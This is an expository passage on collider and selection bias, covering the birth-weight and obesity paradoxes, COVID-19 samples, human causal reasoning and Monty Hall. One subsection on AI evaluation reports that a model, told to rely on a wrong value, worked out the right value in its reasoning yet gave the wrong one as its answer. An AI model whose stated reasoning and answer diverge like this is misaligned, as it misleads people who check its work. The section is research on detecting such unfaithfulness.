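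*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026) recommends that studies include only people who have not used the treatment for a set period beforehand, so that follow-up begins when treatment does. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (2026) attributes many long-standing disagreements between observational studies and trials to avoidable flaws of this kind.

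### The birth-weight paradox

Babies of mothers who smoke are lighter on average and more likely to die. But in the 1960s and early 1970s, the American statistician Jacob Yerushalmy reported that among low-weight babies, those whose mothers smoked were less likely to die. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reversed above about 3,000 grams, where the babies of smokers did worse. Yerushalmy's finding made some people doubt that smoking in pregnancy was harmful.

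Hernández-Díaz and colleagues proposed a collider explanation in 2006, which *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* summarises. Low birth weight has several causes, including smoking, malnutrition and birth defects:

Smoking → Low birth weight ← Birth defect → Death.

Smoking may also affect death directly. A small baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for some other reason, which may be much more dangerous. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* adds that adjusting for every confounder of smoking and death would not remove this bias, which comes from unmeasured causes of low weight.

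An invented example with 100,000 births to smokers and 100,000 to non-smokers reproduces the whole pattern. In each group, 2% of babies have a birth defect, and half of those babies are small. Among babies without a defect, 5% are small if the mother doesn't smoke and 10% if she does. A defect raises the risk of death from 1% to 20%, smoking raises every baby's risk by a fifth, and weight itself has no effect on survival.

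| | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Small babies | 5,900 | 10,800 |
| Share of small babies with a defect | 17% | 9% |
| Death rate, small babies | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Death rate, other babies | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Death rate, all babies | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Smoking harms every baby in this example, but small babies seem to benefit from it because fewer of the smokers' small babies have defects.

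The same crossover appears when researchers compare twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, or mothers who have high blood pressure with those who don't. These risk factors are unlikely to all protect small babies, so the pattern probably comes from how researchers divide the births. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) describes a similar puzzle for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. Pre-eclampsia appears to lower the baby's risk of death directly but raise it by causing premature birth.

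Researchers disagree about the causal role of birth weight. *Racial disparities in infant mortality* examines the Wilcox–Russell hypothesis, under which smoking shifts both the distribution of birth weights and the curve relating weight to mortality towards lower weights. This shift alone changes nobody's survival, and any extra deaths come from a separate rise in the whole curve. Three causal graphs can account for the observed patterns, and only two of them include an effect of birth weight on death. Other researchers think the denominator of the death rate should be all the fetuses still in the womb at a given stage, instead of only the babies born then. None of these accounts requires smoking to protect anyone. Birth defects certainly affect both weight and survival, so the comparison among small babies is biased, but it is less certain that this bias explains the full size of the crossover.

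### The obesity paradox

Among people with coronary artery disease, heart failure or type 2 diabetes, those who are obese often seem to live longer. The proposed graph has the same shape as the one for birth weight:

Obesity → Diabetes ← Hidden cause → Death.

Diabetic patients who are not obese are more likely to have the disease for another reason, which may be deadlier than obesity. *Association of body mass index and long-term mortality* (2023), which found the obesity paradox in a large Polish cohort, gives the example of heart attack patients. Those who are not obese are more likely to have had the attack because they smoke.

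Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, asked how strong these links would have to be. They modelled obesity, the hidden cause, diabetes and death as yes-or-no variables, each affecting about half the population. If obesity has no effect on death within the diabetic group, and each of the three arrows in the graph has an odds ratio of 2.7, the model gives a spurious odds ratio of about 0.95, which is a tiny association in the right direction.

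Suppose that obesity multiplies the odds of death by 2.7 among people who are alike on the hidden cause. Sperrin and colleagues found that the association reversed only when all three links along the collider path were far stronger than this effect, with odds ratios of about 20. Even then, the model gives an observed odds ratio of about 0.96, only slightly below 1. They argued that researchers would be unlikely to overlook a hidden cause that strong. A weaker hidden cause could reverse the association if the true effect of obesity were small, but a small effect would matter less.

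Banack and Kaufman had viewed the collider explanation more favourably, judging a reversal plausible among people with heart disease. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* adds that selecting patients can increase the confounding from smoking, since smokers already tend to be thinner. Sperrin and colleagues' model does not cover this case, because it has only one hidden cause and assumes that this cause is unrelated to obesity in the general population.

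They also cite a protective association in the general population, where nobody has selected people for illness. But Gkatzionis and colleagues say obesity is linked to higher mortality in the population as a whole, which makes this argument weaker than the calculation.

Prostate cancer provides another test because it shows the reverse pattern. Each additional 5 kg/m² of body mass index is associated with a hazard ratio of about 0.9 for being diagnosed and about 1.2 for dying of the disease. Collider bias could work in this direction, because obese men who are diagnosed despite their lower risk are more likely to have some other cause, which might also make the cancer more dangerous. Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025) simulated this process in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox* and concluded that it could not account for the pattern.

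The obesity paradox has several possible explanations besides collider bias. Severe illness makes people lose weight, so thin patients may be thin because they are dying. *Reverse epidemiology of obesity paradox* (2024) also lists fat reserves that help patients through periods of poor nutrition, earlier diagnosis in obese people, and the fact that body mass index is a poor measure of fat. Collider bias probably contributes to the paradox in some groups of patients, but no study has shown that it is the main cause.

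### COVID-19 samples

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers mostly had data on people who had been tested, had gone into hospital or had volunteered through an app. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith and colleagues (2020) argued that selecting people in any of these ways could create misleading associations.

Their simplest example involves health workers. Until late April 2020, Britain mainly tested front-line health workers and patients ill enough for hospital. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 infected health workers become severely ill, compared with 5% of 100,000 other infected people. If all the health workers are tested but only the severe cases among the others are, the data will contain 1,000 health workers, 10% of them severely ill, and 5,000 other people, all severely ill. Health work will look strongly protective even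 though it doubles the risk. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (2026), early studies did find this apparent protection. The collider explanation is convincing here because the testing rules were known, and under those rules both health work and severe illness led to testing.

The case of smoking is less clear. Some hospital studies found surprisingly few smokers among COVID-19 patients. Griffith and colleagues assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and that 27% of the population smoked, but only 5% of the sample did. They let the probability of entering the sample depend on smoking, infection and the combination of the two, and tried many values for the unknowns. In 40% of the combinations of values, selection alone produced an odds ratio between smoking and infection above 2 or below 0.5.

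This shows that the finding could be spurious, but 40% is not the probability that it is. The percentage depends on which combinations the researchers included, and it counts false harm as well as false protection. The researchers also attributed the whole shortage of smokers to selection. Testing the explanation properly would require infection data from people outside the sample, which hospital studies did not have.

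Data from a British symptom-tracking app showed more direct signs of selection bias. Users who took blood-pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors were about twice as likely as others to report symptoms suggesting COVID-19. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio was above four, and among users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective. The app's researchers calculated that selection could explain the association. Patients on these drugs may have paid more attention to their health and used the app more, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to report. But people with severe symptoms may have been too ill to use the app, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

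Griffith and colleagues also examined UK Biobank, a cohort of British volunteers. Only 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had COVID-19 test data at the time. Having been tested was associated with 811 of 2,556 characteristics, including frailty, income, air pollution and genetic ancestry. Any of these 811 could therefore have a distorted association with infection among the people tested. The analysis shows how strongly the tested participants differed from the untested ones, but the researchers could not measure the resulting bias without knowing which untested participants were infected.

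*Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* (2024) likewise treats selection as a demonstrated cause of an association between allergy medicines and COVID-19 testing, but only as a suggested cause of the findings on smoking and ACE inhibitors. *Investigation of potential collider bias* (2025) raises the concern that selection may also bias findings on air pollution and COVID-19 severity, since most of the evidence comes from people who tested positive or went into hospital.

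### Volunteers and health records

The problem also occurs outside emergencies. People who join long-term studies are more educated, more health-conscious and less likely to smoke than the general population. Health records include only people who sought care and could get it. In the earlier example of gout and rheumatoid arthritis from *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, looking only at the rheumatology clinic's patients lowers the risk ratio from 1.0 to 0.11.

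The bias disappears if people come to the clinic because of arthritis alone, but less obvious ways of choosing patients can also cause it. Researchers might include patients from every clinic but accept a gout diagnosis only if a doctor has confirmed it by drawing fluid from a joint. Rheumatologists do this more often than family doctors, so the patients who meet this requirement are mostly the clinic's. Selecting patients by diagnosis code can have the same effect, because specialists are more likely to record the diseases they treat.

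Poverty can be part of the structure as well:

Low income → Being in the records ← Gout.

Low income makes care harder to get, while gout makes people need it. Poorer people who appear in the records are therefore more likely to have a pressing reason to be there, so the link between poverty and gout will look stronger in the records than it is. This graph shows only that the bias is possible. The household interviews by Roberts and colleagues are better evidence that it occurs in practice, although the numbers were small.

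Geneticists sometimes select on a collider deliberately. *Polygenic risk scores in human genetics for study design discovery and translation* (Qu and Hakonarson, 2026) reviews studies that choose people by a score summarising many common genetic variants. Patients who have a disease despite a low score are more likely to have another cause, such as a rare mutation, so they are a good group to search for one. But this selection also distorts associations within the group, and Qu and Hakonarson warn against treating those associations as unbiased estimates of causal effects.

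### Correct answers in AI evaluation

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. One test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes as it should. Some researchers have analysed reasoning only where the final answer was correct. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examined how this filter affects the result.

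They saw two ways in which it could matter. The first involves a collider:

Relying on the written reasoning → Correct answer ← Having a shortcut.

A shortcut is a way of reaching the answer without the written reasoning, such as copying a hint. The second is a fork:

Correct answer ← Difficulty → Responding properly to the change.

Keeping only correct answers leaves a researcher with an easier set of problems. The score may be accurate for those problems but too high for the full set.

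Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. Each model answered the original problem and, separately, a version with one intermediate value replaced. A program calculated the right answer to both, so the researchers could score the response to the change even when the original answer was wrong. The model GLM-5.3 gave these results on 1,000 problems:

| | Responded properly to the change | Did not |
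|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The model responded properly on 507 of the 1,000 problems (50.7%), and on 299 of the 515 with a correct original answer (58.1%). The filter therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). In general, the gap equals the covariance between correctness and a proper response, divided by the share of correct answers. Here that is (0.299 − 0.515 × 0.507) / 0.515, or 0.074.

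Three other models that made mistakes had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the intervals for the two smaller gaps included zero. Two models that answered every problem correctly necessarily had no gap, because the filter removed nothing.

To look for the cause, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of steps that could be changed. With one such step, GLM-5.3 was correct 75% of the time and responded properly to 92% of the changes. With eight, the figures were 36% and 42%. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap, and a different measure of difficulty accounted for 26.6%, so most of the gap remains unexplained on either measure.

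Their detector found no shortcuts in the main experiment, so they did not attribute the gap to a collider. But the detector would have missed a model that silently copied a correct hint, and 72% of the hints were correct. A simplified model based on shortcuts also fitted badly, predicting a gap of 47.7 points for GLM-5.3. The experiment therefore shows that there was selection bias, but not that collider bias contributed to it.

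Shortcuts could still matter elsewhere. In a small separate test, Pan and Pan gave models a wrong value and told them to rely on it. DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in all 12 cases. In one representative case, it worked out the right value in its reasoning but gave the wrong one as its answer. A filter for correct answers would have removed all 12 cases, even though they show the kind of unfaithful reasoning researchers want to find.

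In theory, the filter could reverse the ranking of two models. In one calculation, a model that relies on its reasoning 45% of the time scores 50% after filtering, while a model that does so 70% of the time scores 31%. But this calculation assumes that reasoning without a shortcut leads to the right answer only once in a thousand attempts. When the assumed rate was one in ten, Pan and Pan found reversals in only 3 of the 39,999 combinations they tried.

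They recommend scoring all the answers whenever researchers can determine the correct response to a change. This is possible in arithmetic, but most questions in ordinary language have no single correct answer after an edit. Even when all the answers are scored, a model that got the original problem wrong may respond correctly to the change by coincidence.

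## How do people reason when told what causes what?

Researchers usually have to work out the causal graph themselves. Psychologists have studied an easier task, in which an experimenter describes the whole graph in plain words and asks people for probabilities. Participants don't have to choose which variables to adjust for, but many still treat unrelated causes as related. Many also explain away too little, meaning that when they learn one cause of an effect is present, they don't lower their estimate of the other cause as much as they should.

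### The standard task

Rehder and Waldmann (2017), in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, taught students small invented theories about societies, economies or the weather. Dettki, Lake and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), reproduce the wording. In one version, participants read that high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility, and that low interest in religion also causes it. They then imagined a society with certain features and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to have another. The graph is

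High urbanisation → High mobility ← Low interest in religion.

The graph stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember it. Some read that high urbanisation causes high mobility, and others read that it causes low mobility, so beliefs about real societies should largely cancel out in the averages.

The instructions contain no base rates or causal strengths, so no question has a single correct numerical answer, but the graph does restrict how the answers should relate. While mobility is unknown, the collider blocks the only path between the two causes, so a participant should rate high urbanisation as equally likely whether or not interest in religion is low. Once the participant learns that mobility is high, they should rate high urbanisation as less likely when interest in religion is low.

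To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose that each cause is present in half of societies and, when present, independently produces high mobility 80% of the time. Suppose also that mobility is high in 20% of societies with neither cause. Mobility is then high in 84% of societies with exactly one cause and 97% of those with both.

| What the participant knows | Probability of high urbanisation |
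|---|---|
| nothing | 50% |
| interest in religion is low | 50% |
| interest in religion is normal | 50% |
| mobility is high | 63% |
| mobility is high, interest in religion is low | 54% |
| mobility is high, interest in religion is normal | 81% |

The gap between the last two rows, 27 percentage points, measures how much explaining away there should be.

### What people answer

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), the 48 New York University students who had only the verbal description clearly used it, rating the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. But they also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even though they didn't know whether the effect had occurred. Once they knew that it had, they did explain away, rating one cause as less likely when the other was present, but only by about 10 points.

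A gap of 10 points isn't necessarily an error, because someone might think that mobility is often high for reasons the instructions don't mention. If it is high in half of societies with neither cause, and each cause works only 60% of the time, the correct gap in the example falls from 27 points to 8. The students seem to have allowed for something like this, because they rated the causes well above zero even when the effect was absent.

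Researchers therefore fit the correct model to each participant's answers, choosing the base rates and causal strengths that match them best. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025), by the psychologist Bob Rehder, describes the results of this fitting in a 2024 experiment with the same graph. Participants still explained away much less than the fitted models implied. The positive relation between the causes in their answers is harder to explain by their choice of base rates and strengths, because the model makes the causes independent whatever those values are.

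The rating scale may have contributed to the weak explaining away. Participants moved a slider that started at 50, which could have drawn their answers towards the middle and so closer together. But the starting point could not have made two otherwise equal answers differ.

People commit a Markov violation when they judge two variables to be related even though the stated graph makes them independent. They do this with other graphs too. In the 2024 experiment, some participants learned that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Once we know the interest rate, we should learn nothing more about the deficit from savings. But participants rated a small deficit as more likely when savings were high, whether interest rates were low or normal. They made the same mistake with chains, where the first variable should be irrelevant to the last once we know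 the middle one.

Rehder's *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning* (2014) reported these errors in five experiments. People showed a small but persistent tendency to violate the Markov condition with common causes and common effects, along with weak explaining away. About a quarter of the participants made about 60% of the errors, so an average violation of 10 points can combine much larger errors by some people with smaller ones by others. Rottman and Hastie's 2014 review also found that explaining away was usually weaker than it should be. More than a dozen studies have now found Markov violations.

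### Descriptions and data

People might do better if they could see how often the causes occur together. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* (Rottman and Hastie, 2015) pointed out that researchers had rarely tested this, though experience with individual cases ought to help people reason accurately.

Rehder and Waldmann compared participants who read a description of the causal relations with participants who saw sample cases showing the correlations those relations imply. Both errors were larger among those who read the description, even though it contains the causal graph. People who have seen the cases can answer partly by recalling how often two features went together, without reasoning about causes, so their better answers are weak evidence of better causal reasoning.

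Participants in Rottman and Hastie's 2016 experiments still made these errors after watching a series of cases. When a known middle variable should have made another variable irrelevant, their ratings still differed with that variable, by 19 points in one study and 13 in the other. Rehder and Waldmann's corresponding figures were 6 and 15 points in two conditions. The two laboratories used materials too different for these figures to show how much experience helps.

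### An associative bias

Rehder and Waldmann attribute both errors to a "rich-get-richer" principle, under which the presence of one variable makes every variable connected to it seem more likely. People would then treat two causes as positively related when they should be unrelated. When the effect is present, this tendency would partly offset the negative relation between the causes that explaining away requires.

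People can't be reasoning by association alone, though. If they were, learning that one cause was present would make the other seem more likely even when the effect had occurred, but the students rated it less likely, which is correct. People also understand that setting a variable changes its effects but not its causes. Association could at most add a bias to their causal reasoning.

In the 2014 experiments, imposing a deadline did not increase the errors, so the bias also doesn't seem to be a hasty first impression that people would correct if they thought for longer. The principle describes the pattern of errors well, but it does not explain why careful people would reason this way.

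### Causes that nobody mentioned

Another possibility is that participants answer sensibly about a graph with more in it than the experimenter described. Suppose that low interest rates cause a small trade deficit and high savings only if banks pass the rates on to customers, which happens in 90% of economies. When banks do, each effect follows 90% of the time, and nothing else produces either effect. With low rates, the probability of a small trade deficit is 81%. If savings are also high, the banks must have passed the rates on, and the probability rises to 90%. If savings are normal, the banks may not have done so, and it falls to 43%. These answers are correct for the graph the participant has in mind, although they look like a large Markov violation on the graph the experimenter described.

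Park and Sloman tested this idea in 2013 by varying whether the two links in a graph worked through the same mechanism or different ones. A shared mechanism gives people a reason to suspect a shared obstacle, and participants did violate the Markov condition more often when the mechanism was the same. In one of the three experiments, the differences ranged from almost zero for some judgements to about 20 points for others. This is good evidence that people fill in missing parts of a graph, and that doing so causes some apparent errors.

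A hidden obstacle doesn't explain all of the Markov violations. An obstacle like the banks matters only when interest rates are low, because otherwise there is nothing for it to block. But participants in the 2024 experiment also made Markov violations when rates were normal. Those answers would be rational only if participants had imagined a second hidden factor, such as another cause of both small deficits and high savings. With enough hidden factors, we could defend almost any set of answers, so this explanation needs tests like those of Park and Sloman, who predicted in advance when the violations would appear.

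### Reasoning from a few samples

Davis and Rehder proposed in 2020 that people do reason with the graph they are given, but take a shortcut. Their model, the mutation sampler, works as follows:

1. The reasoner imagines one complete state of the system, such as a society with both causes and the effect.
2. The reasoner considers changing one variable in that state.
3. If the new state is at least as probable, the reasoner moves to it. If it is less probable, the reasoner sometimes moves and sometimes stays, depending on how much less probable it is.
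4. After repeating this several times, the reasoner answers the question from how often each state came up.

With thousands of samples, this procedure gives the correct probabilities. Davis and Rehder assume that people take only a dozen or so, and that they start from a state that obviously fits the causal story. When every cause promotes its effect, the obvious starting states are "everything present" and "everything absent". A short run stays near its starting state, so these two states are sampled too often.

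A simplified calculation for the society example shows how this could produce both errors. In it, a tenth or a fifth of the samples are extra copies of the two starting states, split equally between them, and the rest are in the correct proportions.

| Probability of high urbanisation, given … | Correct | A tenth surplus | A fifth surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| low interest in religion | 50% | 55% | 60% |
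| normal interest in religion | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| high mobility, low interest in religion | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| high mobility, normal interest in religion | 81% | 81% | 81% |

With a surplus of one tenth, the two causes seem related by 10 points, and the explaining-away gap shrinks from 27 points to 22. The last row doesn't change because neither starting state combines high mobility with normal interest in religion.

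Starting from a probable state is reasonable for someone who can take only a few samples. Davis and Rehder showed that it generally makes answers more accurate overall for the same number of samples, although it also biases them in a consistent direction.

The model makes an unusual prediction about causes that prevent their effects. If low interest rates promote small deficits but prevent high savings, the obvious states are those with either small deficits or high savings but not both, so the Markov violations should become negative. They did in Rehder's 2024 experiments, and they became positive again when every link was preventive.

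The 2025 experiment used a graph in which the violations should disappear. In the economic version, low interest rates lead to small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and each of these affects job mobility. For 56 of the 112 students, every cause promoted its effect. For the others, one of the two links into job mobility was preventive. Low interest rates then raise job mobility through one path and lower it through the other, so no state fits all four links and people have no obvious state to start from. If they start from random states, their errors should have no consistent direction.

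In every version, deficits and savings should be unrelated once the interest rate is known. With four promoting links, the students' ratings violated this by 9.6 points on average. With one preventive link, the average violation was about 2.5 points in size and not significantly different from zero. The groups with a preventive link had only about 28 students each, and the evidence for "no violation" over "some violation" was modest, at least 2.6 to 1. But the difference between the conditions was clear (p = 0.004).

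This result is evidence against hidden causes as a full explanation. The links from interest rates to deficits and savings were the same in every condition, so a hidden factor affecting both should have been equally plausible in each. An associative bias is still possible. If people treat a preventive link as a negative association, deficits and savings would be positively associated through interest rates and negatively associated through job mobility, and the two associations could cancel. The same assumption would explain why the violations change sign with one preventive link and change back with two.

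Fitting the models to the ratings doesn't settle the matter either. In the two conditions with a preventive link, a sampler that starts at random fitted only slightly better than one that starts from "everything present" or "everything absent" (178.3 against 178.6 in one condition and 186.3 against 186.6 in the other, where lower is better).

People's inconsistency is stronger evidence for sampling. Someone who draws a few random samples should sometimes give different answers to logically equivalent questions. Kolvoort and colleagues found that the mutation sampler explained this variation better than imprecise slider movements or misread questions did. But if people sample, a deadline should make their errors larger by leaving time for fewer samples, and it did not do so in 2014. The sampler also ignores how each cause works, so it can't explain why Park and Sloman's participants did better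 when the mechanisms were different. The most plausible account combines a shortcut like sampling with a tendency to fill in hidden causes. The shortcut seems to cause the violations that remain when people have no reason to suspect a hidden cause.

### The Monty Hall problem

People do even worse at explaining away in a well-known puzzle. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens one of the other doors that doesn't hide it. The contestant can then stay with the first door or switch to the remaining one. Most people think each of the two unopened doors has a 50% chance and stay, but switching wins two times out of three.

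The graph is

First choice → Door opened ← Location of the prize.

*Rationality, the Bayesian standpoint, and the Monty-Hall problem* credits Glymour with first identifying this structure. The contestant's choice and the location of the prize are unrelated until the host opens a door. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The host would do this half the time if the prize were behind door 1, always if it were behind door 2, and never if it were behind door 3. All three locations were equally likely at first, so the prize is now twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1.

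Burns and Wieth suggested in 2004 that the puzzle is hard because people don't see what this collider implies. In four experiments with about 1,600 students in total, they tried versions in which the reason for the elimination was easier to see. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) describes one version in which the contestant bets on one of three boxers, the other two fight, and the contestant may switch to the winner. If one boxer is the best and always wins, the probabilities are the same as with the doors.

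Other researchers tried to make the host's position clearer. Krauss and Wang asked participants to imagine being the host. Tubau and Alonso turned the puzzle into a card game between two players, and asked some participants to list the possible locations of the winning ace first. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (2015) reviews these studies. The versions compare as follows:

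| Version | Chose or favoured switching | Understood why |
|---|---|---|
| Standard doors | about 15% | 2% gave the correct probability |
| Boxers or a similar contest, best result | 51% | under 20% gave the correct probabilities |
| Imagining being the host | 50% | 39% gave a correct justification |
| Card game | – | 25% gave a correct justification |
| Card game, after listing the possibilities | – | 60% gave a correct justification |

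The figures in the last column measure different things, and Tubau and Alonso had only about 20 students per version. Still, people did better whenever a version drew attention to how the host's options depend on the prize and the first choice.

Burns and Wieth also found that training people on the collider principle helped them with the standard puzzle afterwards. This supports their explanation more directly than the boxing result, which is ambiguous because even someone who hasn't understood the puzzle might bet on a boxer who has just won a fight. Most participants in the boxing study still thought the chance of winning was 50%, even in the version where half of them switched.

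An answer of 50% could come from assuming that any two remaining options are equally likely, or that the host's action changed nothing except the number of doors. Burns (2017), in *Equiprobability principle or "no change" principle?*, distinguished between these assumptions by giving the contestant's door a 30% chance and the other two doors 60% and 10%. If the host leaves the 60% door closed, switching wins 80% of the time. If the host leaves the 10% door closed, switching wins 40% of the time. Someone who thinks that nothing has changed would keep the original ratio between the two remaining doors and say 67% or 25%, or repeat the original 60% or 10%.

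Of the 266 participants, 14% answered 50%, while 51% gave an answer consistent with "no change". Only four gave a correct percentage. Some participants may have half-remembered the standard solution, since 34 of them answered about two-thirds even when the 10% door was left closed. But that can't explain the 25% and 10% answers, which are what we would expect from people who rule out the opened door but ignore why the host opened it. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* describes a similar failure as neglect of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

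The collider isn't the only thing that makes the Monty Hall problem hard. Only about half of undergraduates understand that, before the host does anything, there is a two-thirds chance that the prize is behind one of the two doors the contestant didn't pick. People also expect to feel more regret if they switch and lose than if they stay and lose. This can explain why they stay when they think the chances are equal, but not why they think the chances are equal.

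Playing the game repeatedly makes people switch more often but doesn't help them understand why switching works. After about 250 rounds in one experiment, only one of 17 participants seemed able to describe the best strategy, and that participant showed no clear sign of knowing why it worked. In another experiment, some players who noticed that switching won more often decided that the computer program must be biased.

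## Do people correct for confounding and selection when they learn from data?

People who learn from experience usually have a set of cases and no causal graph. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001), in *Estimating causal strength*, retell an imaginary example by Shafir. A student has taken 50 exams and gone on holiday after half of them. The student remembers being happy more often after staying at home, which seems a good reason to stay at home next time. But the student mostly went away after failing an exam and stayed at home after passing one. These invented figures fit the example:

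| | Happy after a holiday | Happy after staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 5 of 5 (100%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Failed the exam | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All exams | 13 of 25 (52%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |

Holidays helped both after passes and after failures. To see this, the student has to think of the exam result as a possible confounder, sort the memories by result and compare them within each group. In experiments, people can often do this if they have a reason to think the third variable matters. They do worse with selection, because the cases they would need to think about are missing.

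### Sorting cases by a second cause

Spellman tested this kind of sorting with two plant fertilisers in *Acting as Intuitive Scientists* (1996). Participants saw plants one at a time, each given a red liquid, a blue liquid, both or neither, and then rated how well the liquids worked. For three groups of participants, the blue liquid made no difference overall. But among plants with the same red-liquid treatment, it raised the success rate by 33 percentage points for one group, left it unchanged for another and lowered it by 33 points for the third. The groups' ratings fell in the same order. In a companion experiment, the overall difference for one liquid ranged from +50 to −50 points while the difference among comparable plants was always zero, and the ratings hardly changed. Participants were therefore controlling for the other liquid, which they had good reason to watch because both liquids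 were obvious candidate causes.

The third variable can be less obvious. In *Inductive Reasoning and Judgment Interference* (2003), Fiedler and colleagues gave participants a version of Simpson's paradox in which women were less successful than men overall but more successful at each of two universities. They compare the reasoning this requires to analysis of covariance, which compares groups after adjusting for another variable. Someone who can adjust for university in their head still has to decide whether they should. If gender affects which university people choose, the university is a mediator, as the department was at Berkeley.

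Waldmann and Hagmayer examined that decision directly. In their first experiment, 36 students studied a two-page list of 80 fruit samples and judged whether irradiation improved or spoiled the fruit.

| | Good, irradiated | Good, not irradiated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 16 of 36 (44%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | −31 points |
| The other page | 0 of 4 (0%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | −14 points |
| Both pages | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | +20 points |

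Students who read that the pages showed two kinds of fruit, which irradiation might affect differently, gave an average rating of −4.3 on a scale from −10 (strong deterioration) to +10 (strong improvement). Those who read that two investigators had each tested a random share of the samples averaged +5.2, and a control group told nothing about any grouping averaged +4.8. Half the students saw a mirror image of these figures, and the averages account for that. Students therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same list, depending on whether the grouping looked like something that could affect the fruit.

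The students who knew about the kinds of fruit got the direction of the effect right. If we give the two kinds equal weight, irradiation lowers the share of good fruit from 44% to 22%. The students who ignored the investigators were following their instructions, but the list should have made them suspicious, because random assignment would almost never give one investigator 36 of the 40 irradiated samples and the other only four. If the first investigator also had lower standards for "good" fruit, the investigator would be a confounder, and splitting the list by investigator would have been right.

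### Effects that aren't there

Psychologists use the term "illusion of causality" for seeing an effect where there is none. Waldmann and Hagmayer's second experiment produced this illusion with a useless drug. Forty students turned over 80 cards, one at a time, each describing a patient with a fictitious tropical disease. The front gave the patient's sex and whether they had taken the drug, and the back showed whether they had recovered. With or without the drug, 80% of men and 20% of women recovered. But 30 of the 40 patients who took the drug were men, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not, so 65% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 35% of those who did not.

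Half the students read one extra sentence, which warned that the drug might affect men and women differently because it was based on a hormone. The cards came either sorted by sex or in random order. The students then rated the drug from 0 (no effect) to 10 (strong effect):

| | Cards sorted by sex | Cards in random order |
|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Without the hint | 4.9 | 3.6 |

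Only the students who had both the hint and the sorted cards came close to the right answer. The other three averages did not differ reliably from one another. Every card stated the patient's sex, so the students were overlooking a confounder they had been shown. With the cards in random order, though, the task tested memory as well as reasoning. The students could not take notes, and a full comparison requires eight running counts, one for each combination of sex, treatment and outcome. Each group also had only about ten students, and the scale had no negative values, so any individual errors would have pushed the average above zero.

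Waldmann and Hagmayer describe a 1992 study by Schaller and O'Brien in which the same failure led people to misjudge a group. One group solved fewer anagrams than another, but it had attempted longer ones and did better after accounting for length. Participants overlooked length unless they had extra time or were told to organise the results by length. People could form an unfair stereotype this way from accurate observations.

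People are more likely to interpret a correlation as causal when they can see a plausible mechanism. In an experiment by Koslowski, also described in Waldmann and Hagmayer's review, people heard either that patients recovered more often when a hospital extended its visiting hours or that they recovered faster in rooms with heavy curtains. They rated the first link as more causal. It is reasonable to use background knowledge this way, but it doesn't protect against confounding. For example, a hospital that can manage long visiting hours may also have more nurses, which could explain why more patients recover.

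### Using the role of the third variable

In the experiments so far, the third variable was either a possible cause of the outcome or irrelevant to it. Waldmann and Hagmayer's third experiment tested whether people also know when not to control for a relevant variable. They recruited 96 students, none of whom had taken a course in statistics or experimental methods, and gave them all the same list of 100 cases. In one version, the question was whether genetically altered fruit damages the gut. Damage occurred in 66% of cases with the fruit and 24% of cases without it. With or without the fruit, damage occurred in 80% of cases when the third variable was present and 10% when it was absent.

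The students could take notes, and each had a diagram that assigned the third variable one of four roles:

| Diagram | Should the third variable be held fixed? | Students' ratings of the fruit's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit → Damage ← Bacteria | yes | lower |
| Damage ← Fruit → Red skin | no | higher |
| Fruit → Damage → Flatulence | no | higher |
| Irradiation → Altered fruit → Damage | not if the diagram is right | higher |

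The students gave significantly lower ratings with the bacteria than with any of the other three variables, for which the ratings did not differ significantly. A version with invented chemicals gave the same pattern, so the students were not relying on what they knew about stomachs. On average, they adjusted more for another cause of the damage than for effects of the damage or other effects of the fruit, as the back-door criterion recommends.

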